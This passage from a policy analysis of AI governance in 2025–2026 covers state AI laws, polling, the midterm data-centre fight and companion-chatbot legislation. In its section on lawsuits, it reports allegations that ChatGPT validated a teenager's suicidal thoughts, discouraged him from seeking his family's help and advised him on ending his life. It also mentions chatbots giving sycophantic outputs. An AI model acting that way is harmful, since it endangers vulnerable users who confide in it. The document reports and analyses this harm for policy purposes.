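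The same correction makes 2026 look stronger. By 1 July 2026 the states had passed 109 AI laws, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states with a new AI law had fallen from 39 to 29. Four states had no regular session in 2026. Federal pressure may also have reduced the number of states taking part, as Babwah Brennen suggests. If NYU's 2025 count for those four states was similar to Stanford HAI's, the other states had passed about 90 laws by July 2025, compared with 109 a year later.

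The July figure also came before California's main round of legislation. The state had not yet passed an AI law that year, though it had passed 20 in 2025. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September the legislature had approved a new set of bills and the governor had signed several on chatbots and independent audits. On 1 December the technology trade association CCIA (2026) reported that nearly every state with an active session had introduced bills to regulate AI in 2026, and it expected more in 2027. CCIA wants a single national approach, which gives it a reason to emphasize state activity, but its description agrees with the independent counts.

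### Laws on frontier models

Very few of these laws concern the most capable models. Two of the 144 laws on MultiState's list, passed by California and New York in 2025, were the first state laws on frontier-model safety. Both require developers of these models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents to regulators.

A few states introduced similar bills in 2026. Illinois legislators passed one that adds yearly audits by outside firms, while Connecticut adopted only protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers. States therefore passed no such laws in 2023 or 2024, two in 2025, and one broad law and one narrow provision in 2026. This series is too short to show a trend, and it started two years after the surge in hearings. The delay fits Peters and Hogwood's finding that government action can peak later than public concern.

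Most of the other laws of 2025 required little or nothing of AI companies. By MultiState's count, 27 of the 144 contained no mandates and 22 bound only public bodies. The largest group, 67 laws, dealt with deepfakes, usually by punishing the people who make or spread them. Only 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Of the 26 such laws passed by November, MultiState classed four as broad mandates on developers. Some state laws limit regulation instead. Montana's "right to compute" law limits the restrictions that government can place on the use of computing resources, but it counts toward the total in the same way as California's safety law.

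Counting laws can also understate the effect of a few. Many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters or main offices in California, so one statute there can cover more frontier AI development than similar statutes in a dozen other states. Stanford HAI cautions that one major law may matter more than dozens of narrow ones. For catastrophic risk, going from no state laws to two probably mattered more than the increase in all AI laws from 131 to 150.

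### Debate in 33 parliaments

Evidence from other countries also counts against a short spike. Stanford HAI found that the number of legislative sessions mentioning AI in 75 countries and territories rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual search for terms related to AI and automation found 19,411 candidate speeches. A language model then identified those about AI and work and classified what each speaker thought should be done. On 538 speeches that a researcher had also coded by hand, the model agreed with the researcher 97.8 percent of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work.

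The share of speeches that matched the AI search terms grew by 60 percent, from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. It should have been falling by then if 2023 had been the peak of a spike. The search terms were deliberately broad, so the level of AI debate is less certain than its direction. The data begin after ChatGPT's release, so they can't be used to measure how far attention had already jumped from 2022.

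Speeches on AI and work rose from 18.0 percent of the candidates in 2023 to 33.8 percent in 2026. Combined with the overall shares, this means work accounted for about three-fifths of the growth in AI debate. Speeches on all other aspects of AI, including safety, grew only from about 0.87 to 1.13 percent of the total.

Debate about AI grew, but speakers who proposed responses to AI and work called for investment more often than restriction. Investment and help with adopting the technology made up 55.2 percent of the proposed responses, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent and compensation for workers 2.3 percent. The largest topic within regulation was copyright and the protection of creative work and media. These proportions apply only to work and might be different for weapons or loss of control. Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties, which are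 best placed to pass laws, favoured investment more than opposition parties did.

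## Public opinion: broad support and low priority

By late 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and wanted the government to keep it under human control. But the issue had low salience in elections, meaning that very few people chose a candidate because of it.

A lasting change in AI politics needs both broad support and high priority among voters. If voters agree with a policy but don't care much about it, a politician can agree with them and do nothing. If they care a great deal but are divided, any action angers about as many voters as it pleases. Support and priority can also change separately, as they did for the environment.

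### Support for slowing and controlling AI

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think it was developing too quickly, at 76 percent compared with 54 percent.

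*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, which is Trump's main argument against a slowdown. But respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll does not show which goal someone would give up if they called both human control and economic growth extremely important.

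Other polls from the same autumn found majorities or near-majorities on the same side. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a study in which more than half of respondents opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

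These polls measure opinion in 2026 and can't show when it formed. The majority could reflect concern that jumped in 2023 and stayed high, climbed steadily, or rose only in the summer of 2026. Only yearly polls since 2022 that asked similar samples the same question could distinguish these possibilities. A recent rise is at least plausible, since Ortutay and Sanders describe the fear of AI escaping human control as a concern that has lately become more pressing.

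Neither party had gained much from the public's unease. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the subject, while 21 percent trusted the Republicans more. The largest group, 39 percent, trusted neither.

### How wording and sponsors change the answer

Much of the polling in 2026 was about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split evenly, 40 to 40 percent, on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town (Lundry 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*).

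Poll results differ even when the questions ask about data centres at the same distance from respondents. In November, exit polls by NBC and CBS both found that 76 percent of voters opposed a data centre in their community, while Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reported 57 percent for the same month. Many of these opinions may not be firmly held, because in June CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few Americans said they knew a lot about the subject.

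An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot.ai shows how much a question's wording can inflate an issue's apparent importance to voters. In late October the firm randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to people who said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent said data centres had influenced them. With about 976 people in each half, the standard error of the difference is roughly 2.2 points, so chance can't explain the 24-point gap. Asking "how much" assumes some influence, and many people go along with that assumption.

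OpenAI paid for this survey. The company needs data centres and would benefit if politicians thought voters didn't care about them. The random split still makes the comparison between the two wordings reliable.

Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, has the opposite interest. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a survey the group cited after the election. Voters in battleground districts gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres, and agreed by 56 to 20 percent that Trump and the Republicans put data centres ahead of the American people. The AP-NORC poll in September found a gap of only two points between the parties on AI. That poll covered all adults and a broader subject, so both results may be accurate, but the 21-point advantage is weak evidence of how voters see the parties on AI in general.

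### AI as a voting issue in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 by wide margins, and commentators disagreed about how much AI had to do with it. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that voters punished Trump's party partly for supporting data centres. Lundry thinks the election was about the cost of living. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who found AI at the very bottom of the list of what drove people's votes.

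Estimates of the share of voters who cared range from 1 to 57 percent:

| What pollsters asked | Poll | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drove your vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1% AI | Mills |
| Most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October | 3% AI data centres | Reason |
| Most important issue in your vote | TrueDot.ai for OpenAI, October | 3% data centres, 14th of 15 issues | Lundry |
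| Importance to your vote | AP Voter Poll, November | About 25% called AI data centres crucial | Lundry |
| Influence of candidates' positions, after a yes-or-no question | TrueDot.ai for OpenAI, October | 33% a lot or some | Lundry |
| Importance to your vote for Congress | NBC exit poll, November | 56% called AI and data centres crucial or major | Lundry |
| Influence of candidates' positions, asked directly | TrueDot.ai for OpenAI, October | 57% a lot or some | Lundry |

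The figures were lowest when people had to pick the most important issues and highest when they could rate many issues as important. In NBC's exit poll, 90 percent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, compared with 89 percent for the cost of living, 74 percent for the war in Iran, 73 percent for immigration enforcement and 56 percent for AI and data centres, the lowest of the five. These shares add up to 382 percent, so the average voter rated almost four of the five issues as crucial or major.

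Issues fell in a similar order in the AP Voter Poll. About a quarter of voters called AI data centres crucial, while roughly half said the same of the cost of living and of corruption, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026). Asked in the same poll for the single most important issue facing the country, about four in ten named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

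Even 3 percent of voters can matter in a close race. Suppose they voted on data centres alone and split 76 to 24 against them, like voters in the exit polls. If they would otherwise have divided evenly between the parties, a candidate who was alone in opposing data centres would improve their margin by

0.03 × (0.76 − 0.24) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat whose advertisements called the Republican Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", won a Senate seat there by about five points. The calculation leaves out people for whom data centres were a secondary reason, which would raise the figure. It also ignores the fact that many of the 3 percent would have voted for the same party anyway, which would lower it.

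Party loyalty seems to have been stronger than dislike of data centres. According to CBS figures cited by Lundry, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed having a data centre in their community. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that Republicans still voted mostly for Republican candidates.

The results of individual campaigns are hard to interpret. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) points to Texas, where the Democrats James Talarico and Gina Hinojosa both campaigned against data centres and won. But Democrats had many other advantages that year, and Reason acknowledges that those who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats could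 no longer stand out by opposing them. Campaigns may also have advertised most where they were already struggling.

These results don't show that attention lasted from 2023. Reason calls data centres practically a non-issue as late as 2025 and assumes that nobody would have named them as a top concern in 2024. Voters' interest therefore seems to have begun with a new grievance three years after the first surge. That is closer to a second surge than to a lasting increase, though one election can't show whether the interest will continue.

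### The data-centre ballot measures

On the same day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Ohio had 21 of them and Illinois seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported them, so all but one went against data centres. Lundry's tracker includes 47 measures, nine of which never use the words "data center", and opponents won 46 of them.

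The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. Rejecting that rule is weak evidence of support for data centres.

Across all 47 measures, about 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes favored restrictions. This is close to the 76 percent in the national exit polls, so people voted much as they answered pollsters. But the places that voted were not typical, because many had a dispute over a particular project. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on four rezonings covering about 546 acres. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned all four rezonings by about 80 percent.

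A referendum is a better test of support than of salience. People who are already at the polls answer a single question, and they can vote against a data centre without giving up anything else they want. The effort of collecting signatures shows that some residents cared a great deal, but the size of the majority doesn't show how many did.

Voters supported procedures much less than bans. The side favouring restrictions averaged 81 percent on advisory questions about whether people wanted data centres and 79 percent on specific projects, but only 51 percent on five measures that set rules for approving developments without mentioning data centres. Sprigg Township in Ohio adopted zoning, its only means of influencing a planned data centre, with 53 percent of 627 ballots. Five local votes are weak evidence, but they should worry advocates of frontier regulation, which consists mostly of procedures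 such as audits, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### Bills, jobs and loss of control

Most of the opposition to data centres had little to do with catastrophic risk. When TrueDot.ai asked voters for their main worry about data centres, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the power grid and 13 percent water use. In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also links the ballot results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

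Distrust and a sense of powerlessness contributed too. In the TrueDot.ai survey, 28 percent said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the facilities themselves. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether technology companies would use them to collect more personal information. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, connects the mood with years of distrust of social media companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard young union members in Michigan worry that AI would eliminate the careers they were starting.

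In the AP-NORC poll, about the same share also wanted workers protected as wanted AI kept under human control. The question about control comes closest to the advocates' main concern, but respondents may have been thinking of anything from an unreliable chatbot to a system that escapes its developers. Nick Penniman of the political reform group Issue One understood the case for starting regulation with protections for children, but he wanted a federal agency able to evaluate AI systems before their release.

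Voters with these different concerns can support the same candidate, but addressing each concern requires a different law. A town that bans data centres may protect its water supply and spare its residents higher electricity bills, but an AI developer can build elsewhere and has no new duty to test its models.

### Whether support matters without priority

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht argues that favourable polls do little for AI safety because the issue disappears when people rank their priorities. Politicians have time for only a few causes, and a law that restrains AI companies makes powerful enemies, so doing nothing is safer if voters won't reward them for it. Leicht adds that opponents of regulation can connect their position to things voters do care about, such as economic growth and less bureaucracy.

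In 2026, opponents of data centres made a similar connection by linking AI to household bills. Leicht wrote soon after Vance's 2025 speech in Paris, when AI was not yet linked to the cost of living. This link helps people who want fewer data centres more than it helps those who want safer models, because voters angry about electricity prices may be satisfied once technology companies pay for their own power.

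The main reply to Leicht is that public support can block unpopular decisions even when it can't produce new laws. Voters may ignore a politician's failure to regulate AI, but a politician who visibly sides with the industry gives an opponent something to campaign on, and the campaign can make voters care. Climate Power's memo cites $311 million spent on advertisements that mentioned AI data centres, in 137 races. Mamo observed that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo inferred, without having seen their private polling, that they were responding to public resistance. If so, governors of both parties changed their stance because of an issue that about 3 percent of voters put first.

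This protection is weaker for rules that voters can't see. People living near a proposed data centre can find out where it would be built and when the council will decide. The duty to report large training runs had no site or decision date, so Trump could revoke it on the first day of his new term with little risk that voters would notice.

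## The move from catastrophic risk to child safety and companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, AI systems built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, were the busiest subject in American state AI law in 2026, though legislators had hardly discussed them in 2023. State legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them in the first half of the year, and 14 states passed laws, according to Babwah Brennen. Voters can grasp the purpose of these laws more easily than that of a reporting duty for large training runs, because their own children may have the chatbots on their phones. But the laws do little directly about catastrophic risk. They could be a sign that concern about AI in general lasted, or that the concern about catastrophic risk that mattered to advocates did not.

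### The lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Megan Garcia brought the first of two lawsuits that shaped the debate. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. That October Garcia sued the company and Google, which had close ties to it, in a Florida federal court. She claimed that the app was a defective product and that the company had been negligent and had failed to warn users of its dangers. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, treating the app as a product under liability law and declining, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

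Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, four months after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, summarises their allegations that, over several months, ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and advised him on ending his life. The Raines also allege that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of the model he used. OpenAI denies responsibility.

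The committee lists several similar cases. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, but her family didn't sue Character.AI until September 2025. Some of the harm behind the 2026 laws was therefore already happening during the first surge, before legislators knew about it. These are allegations. Roughly half of American teenagers report using companion chatbots, so a death after heavy use doesn't by itself show that the chatbot contributed. The complaints rely on what the chatbots wrote.

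On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children. The FTC used its power to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry created no new safety duty, but Trump's appointees ran the agency, and Trump had revoked a different reporting duty for AI developers eight months earlier.

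### California's two chatbot laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025 (Nguyễn, 2025, *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI, protect kids and teens*). Companies must have a published protocol to stop their chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. They must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

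California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by whether it can meet a user's social needs. An Assembly committee therefore thinks that general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify, which would bring some developers of frontier models under the law. But the law does not require an outside audit or a risk assessment, and its special duties to minors don't apply when a company doesn't know a user's age.

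Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stronger bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the systems would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. An earlier draft went further, requiring developers to classify their systems by potential harm to children and imposing stricter safety requirements on high-risk ones, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Early in 2026 the bill's sponsor, the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. They dropped it after other child-safety groups objected to bypassing the legislature, but legislators used its framework for a new bill, SB 1119.

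Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. It requires child-safety risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls. By default, a child can use a chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day (Xinhua, *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots*, 2026). Companies must also alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). OpenAI supported the law.

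### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Blumenthal, the two senators who led the 2023 hearing on licensing, also wrote the GUARD Act, the best-known federal chatbot bill. Garcia testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, and Hawley introduced the bill the next month. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18 and require them to verify users' ages. Companies would also have to tell all users that a chatbot is not human and has no professional credentials. They could face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct or encouraged them to harm themselves.

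The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026 (eWeek, *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*). The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. Civil-liberties and privacy groups objected that its language was too broad (The Record, *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*).

The House passed its own package of child online-safety measures on 29 June. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes the vote as overwhelming. A Senate committee then approved four competing proposals, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The chambers agreed much more on the subject than on which duties to impose, as one would expect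 from Downs's cycle once legislators turn from alarm to the burdens of a solution.

### What the states passed and what they dropped

Of the 14 states that had passed companion-chatbot or similar laws by July 2026, Republicans controlled eight and Democrats six. Babwah Brennen counts only two such states in 2025, California and New York, both Democratic. Like the laws in those two states, most of the newer ones require warnings that the chatbot is not human and measures against self-harm and sexual content. The parties differ over how to protect children, and bills with Republican support more often include strong age verification and parental oversight.

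The split is only a tendency. In June, New York's Democratic-controlled legislature passed a ban on companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The governor had not signed it by late August.

The Republican lead also depends on what counts as a chatbot law. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in late August, five of them from 2025. Of the other 11, seven came from Democratic-controlled states and four from Republican-controlled states. Both counts show that the subject appeals to both parties. The Future of Privacy Forum, which publishes the tracker, has counted nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026.

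Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared from the agenda over the same period. Colorado's 2024 act, the leading example, required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then greatly reduced its scope before that date and passed a chatbot law in the same session.

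Narrower consumer protections did better. States passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, including in Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington, while Connecticut and Nebraska regulated prices that companies adjust with AI. Data-centre laws changed more in content than in number (28 by July 2026, compared with 27 a year earlier). For about 15 years they had mostly granted tax breaks, but in 2026 Oklahoma required electricity companies to charge large users for the costs they cause, Idaho limited which water sources data centres could use for cooling, and Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment.

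### Why child safety moved faster

Parents of dead or injured children watched the Judiciary Committee vote on the GUARD Act. Hawley shared their testimony and told the committee, "This should not happen in the United States of America", according to Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school. Nobody could give similar testimony about an AI catastrophe, because none had happened.

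However, Colorado's retreat shows that real victims aren't enough to sustain regulation. People rejected by a biased hiring tool are also harmed, but they rarely find out why they were turned down. A researcher may be able to show that a tool rejects one group more often without being able to name anyone it wronged. The chatbot cases had names, photographs and transcripts, which are easier to present at a hearing than a difference in rejection rates.

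The families could also act before legislators did. Garcia sued under long-established product liability and negligence law, which required no AI agency or new statute. Her case gave legislators a detailed account of the alleged harm and companies a financial reason to change. Character.AI barred users under 18 after the lawsuits, and OpenAI introduced parental controls after the Raines sued. States then began to make such suits easier. By April 2026, three had passed laws exposing chatbot companies to civil claims and 25 were considering them, according to *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026).

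Politicians of both parties also felt that they had failed to act on social media. PYMNTS describes lawmakers as sensitive to criticism of that failure and eager to show that they could do better with chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) reports that Democrats had introduced 53 percent of the chatbot bills the forum was tracking in March 2026, and Republicans 46 percent. A senator close to the industry on one AI issue could still support restrictions on another. Jon Husted, whom Sherrod Brown's advertisements attacked over data centres, co-sponsored a companion-chatbot bill with the Democrat Andy Kim in July, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

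Companies had less reason to fight every bill because they could bargain over which products each one covered. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to exempt some of their key products. OpenAI supported SB 1119, but the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposed it unless legislators made it easier to comply with.

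### The effect of the child-safety exemption

Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws made child safety a politically safer subject for state legislators. It listed child safety and data-centre infrastructure among the subjects that the federal government should leave to the states. This exemption applied only to the law that the White House would propose to Congress, so federal lawyers could still challenge state laws on these subjects. But Republican legislators could support such laws without appearing to defy the president.

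By Babwah Brennen's count, the number of Republican-controlled states with companion-chatbot laws rose from zero to eight, which is consistent with the exemption having an effect. But the number of Democratic-controlled states with such laws also rose, from two to six, and Democrats had less need of Trump's permission. Interest in the topic was also growing before the order. SB 243, the GUARD Act and the FTC inquiry all date from autumn 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum, which uses a broader definition, counts five states that passed chatbot laws that year, including Republican-controlled Utah and New Hampshire.

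Other subjects give a rough comparison. Data centres had the same exemption, and the laws on them became stricter, but the number of laws barely changed. Limits on health insurers spread without a listed exemption. Colorado had postponed its discrimination act months before the order. The exemption probably drew some legislators, especially Republicans, towards child safety and reduced the risk for others, but it did not create the interest in the subject. Babwah Brennen likewise thinks both exempt topics would have attracted attention without the exemption.

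### Whether concern about AI persisted or changed subject

The chatbot laws are evidence of a lasting rise in AI governance if they continued the concern of 2023 on a subject where it was easier to legislate. Hawley and Blumenthal are the best evidence of this continuity. Adam Schiff, whose MONITOR Act would license advanced models, also co-sponsored a child-safety bill for chatbots with the Republican John Curtis, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Encode, a youth-led group that had campaigned for California's frontier-model bills, supported SB 1119 and wanted it strengthened.

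Most of the campaign seems to have come from elsewhere, though. Newsom signed SB 1119 as one of 13 online child-safety bills, several of them about social media. Its supporters included Mothers Against Media Addiction, and Newsom signed it weeks after Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle 29 states' claims that it had designed features to addict children, as Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) reported. Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) criticises many chatbot bills for copying ineffective social-media rules such as age verification and blanket bans. This objection is also evidence of where the bills came from. The long-running online child-safety movement would probably have taken up chatbots even if nobody had published a letter about extinction.

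The laws are therefore good evidence that AI remained on the agenda and weak evidence that the advocates' campaign of 2023 kept it there.

The timing counts against the claim that child safety pushed catastrophic risk aside. Newsom vetoed the frontier-model bill SB 1047 in September 2024, a month before Garcia sued. Trump revoked the federal reporting duty in January 2025, before any state had passed a companion-chatbot law. Child safety could not have caused either loss, though it may have made recovery harder.

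State law on catastrophic risk did not return to its earlier level either. California and New York passed their frontier-safety laws in 2025, the same year as their first companion-chatbot laws. The Governor of California (2025) lists both the frontier-safety law (SB 53) and the companion-chatbot law (SB 243) among the bills from a single session. The two states do not seem to have simply dropped catastrophic risk in favor of companion chatbots.

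Catastrophic risk lost some of its share of attention and did not gain the broad support that child safety had. By July 2026, none of the eight Republican-controlled states with chatbot laws had passed a frontier-safety law. The new frontier-safety laws came only from Democratic-controlled states, even though a Republican White House had started to delay some advanced models on national-security grounds. A combined count of child-safety and frontier-safety laws would show a step increase across both parties and obscure how small the rise in frontier-safety laws was.

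### Audits, risk assessments and legislative time

Child-safety law could still help advocates if it creates methods and institutions that governments later apply to frontier models. Some of its demands are already close to what Altman proposed in 2023. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked 13 companies to test their models before release for harmful delusional and sycophantic outputs (those that tell users what they want to hear), and to recall products if they could not stop them. The version of SB 1119 that the California Assembly committee analysed in July would make companies prevent excessive sycophancy towards children. Checking compliance would mean testing how a model behaves over many conversations, which is closer to a frontier-model evaluation than checking that a warning appears on screen.

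Audits are the most likely tool to carry over. On 9 September 2026, the day before signing SB 1119, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that assess AI. AB 1405 creates a state registry by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits it covers. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the covered audits include any assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That definition is not specific to children, so the same registry could serve a later law requiring audits of frontier models.

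Child-safety audits may begin before the registry opens, which would give auditors experience and income by then. The July version of SB 1119 required the attorney general to adopt audit regulations by January 2028, with annual audits beginning 180 days later. If the final law kept that schedule, companies would be paying for AI audits by mid-2028. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the audit laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that the laws would add to a patchwork of different rules.

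The content of a child-safety audit transfers less well to frontier models. SB 1119 calls for companies to estimate the likelihood of harm from data on actual use, which millions of conversations can supply. There is no similar record of AI-assisted pandemics or models escaping control, so auditors of frontier models have to infer the risk from tests of dangerous capabilities and from the developer's security. The July bill also applied to whoever makes a chatbot available to a user in California, so a developer that ran a dangerous model only inside its own laboratory would have no duty under it.

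Duties of care carry over to catastrophic risk even less well. Another law in the September package makes large social media companies liable if they injure a child by failing to exercise ordinary care, with damages of up to $1 million per child or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater. The threat of damages gives a company reason to take precautions when it can afford to pay them. But a catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth, in which case the threat of a lawsuit would not make it take enough care. Regulators would need to act before the harm, as the advocates had argued in 2023.

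Competition for legislative time is easier to see in Congress than in the states. California passed chatbot and frontier laws in one session and chatbot and audit laws in another. The House brought its child-safety package to the floor in June 2026, but none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the floor by mid-September. Those bills might have stalled anyway, but a member who has voted to protect children from chatbots can tell voters that Congress has acted on AI.

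A federal child-safety law could also weaken state rules on frontier models if it broadly preempted, or overrode, state AI laws. Babwah Brennen warns that a federal law on either subject could seriously disrupt recent state regulation if it came with strong preemption or a general ban on state action. Members of Congress who wanted the protections for children would then have to decide whether to accept losing the state frontier laws.

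## Whether one US election explains the reversal

The election of November 2024 accounts for most of the change in US federal AI policy in 2025. It accounts for much less of the wider retreat from AI safety, which had begun in California and France before Americans voted. People who think 2023 brought a lasting step up often treat the election as an accident that hid it. Their masking argument has three premises, and different evidence would count against each:

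1. Demand for AI governance stayed high after 2023. Falling public concern would count against this, as would legislatures losing interest in AI.
2. Voters put opponents of AI regulation in office for reasons unrelated to AI. Signs that AI policy helped decide the election would count against this, as would signs that the policies of 2023 had created the opposition.
3. Policy would otherwise have continued in the direction of 2023. A retreat that began before the election would count against this, as would a similar retreat in countries whose politics had not changed in the same way.

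The first premise holds for AI in general, since congressional hearings stayed frequent and the states passed a record number of AI laws in 2025. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, which few of those laws address. Optimism about the benefits of AI products also rose between 2022 and 2024, by 10 percent in France and Germany and by 4 percent in the United States, according to Ipsos polling cited by Kraus. The American increase is too small to explain why federal policy reversed within days of an inauguration.

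### What the new administration changed

Trump had promised to revoke Executive Order 14110 long before he did so on 20 January 2025. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans called the order "dangerous" and pledged to repeal it (Fortune, 2024). Eric Gastfriend of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation said agencies froze their work on Biden's AI policies as soon as the order was revoked (Fortune, 2025).

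Trump signed a replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 January. It made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with this aim. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI, and Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. The order placed no new duty on developers to replace the old reporting requirement.

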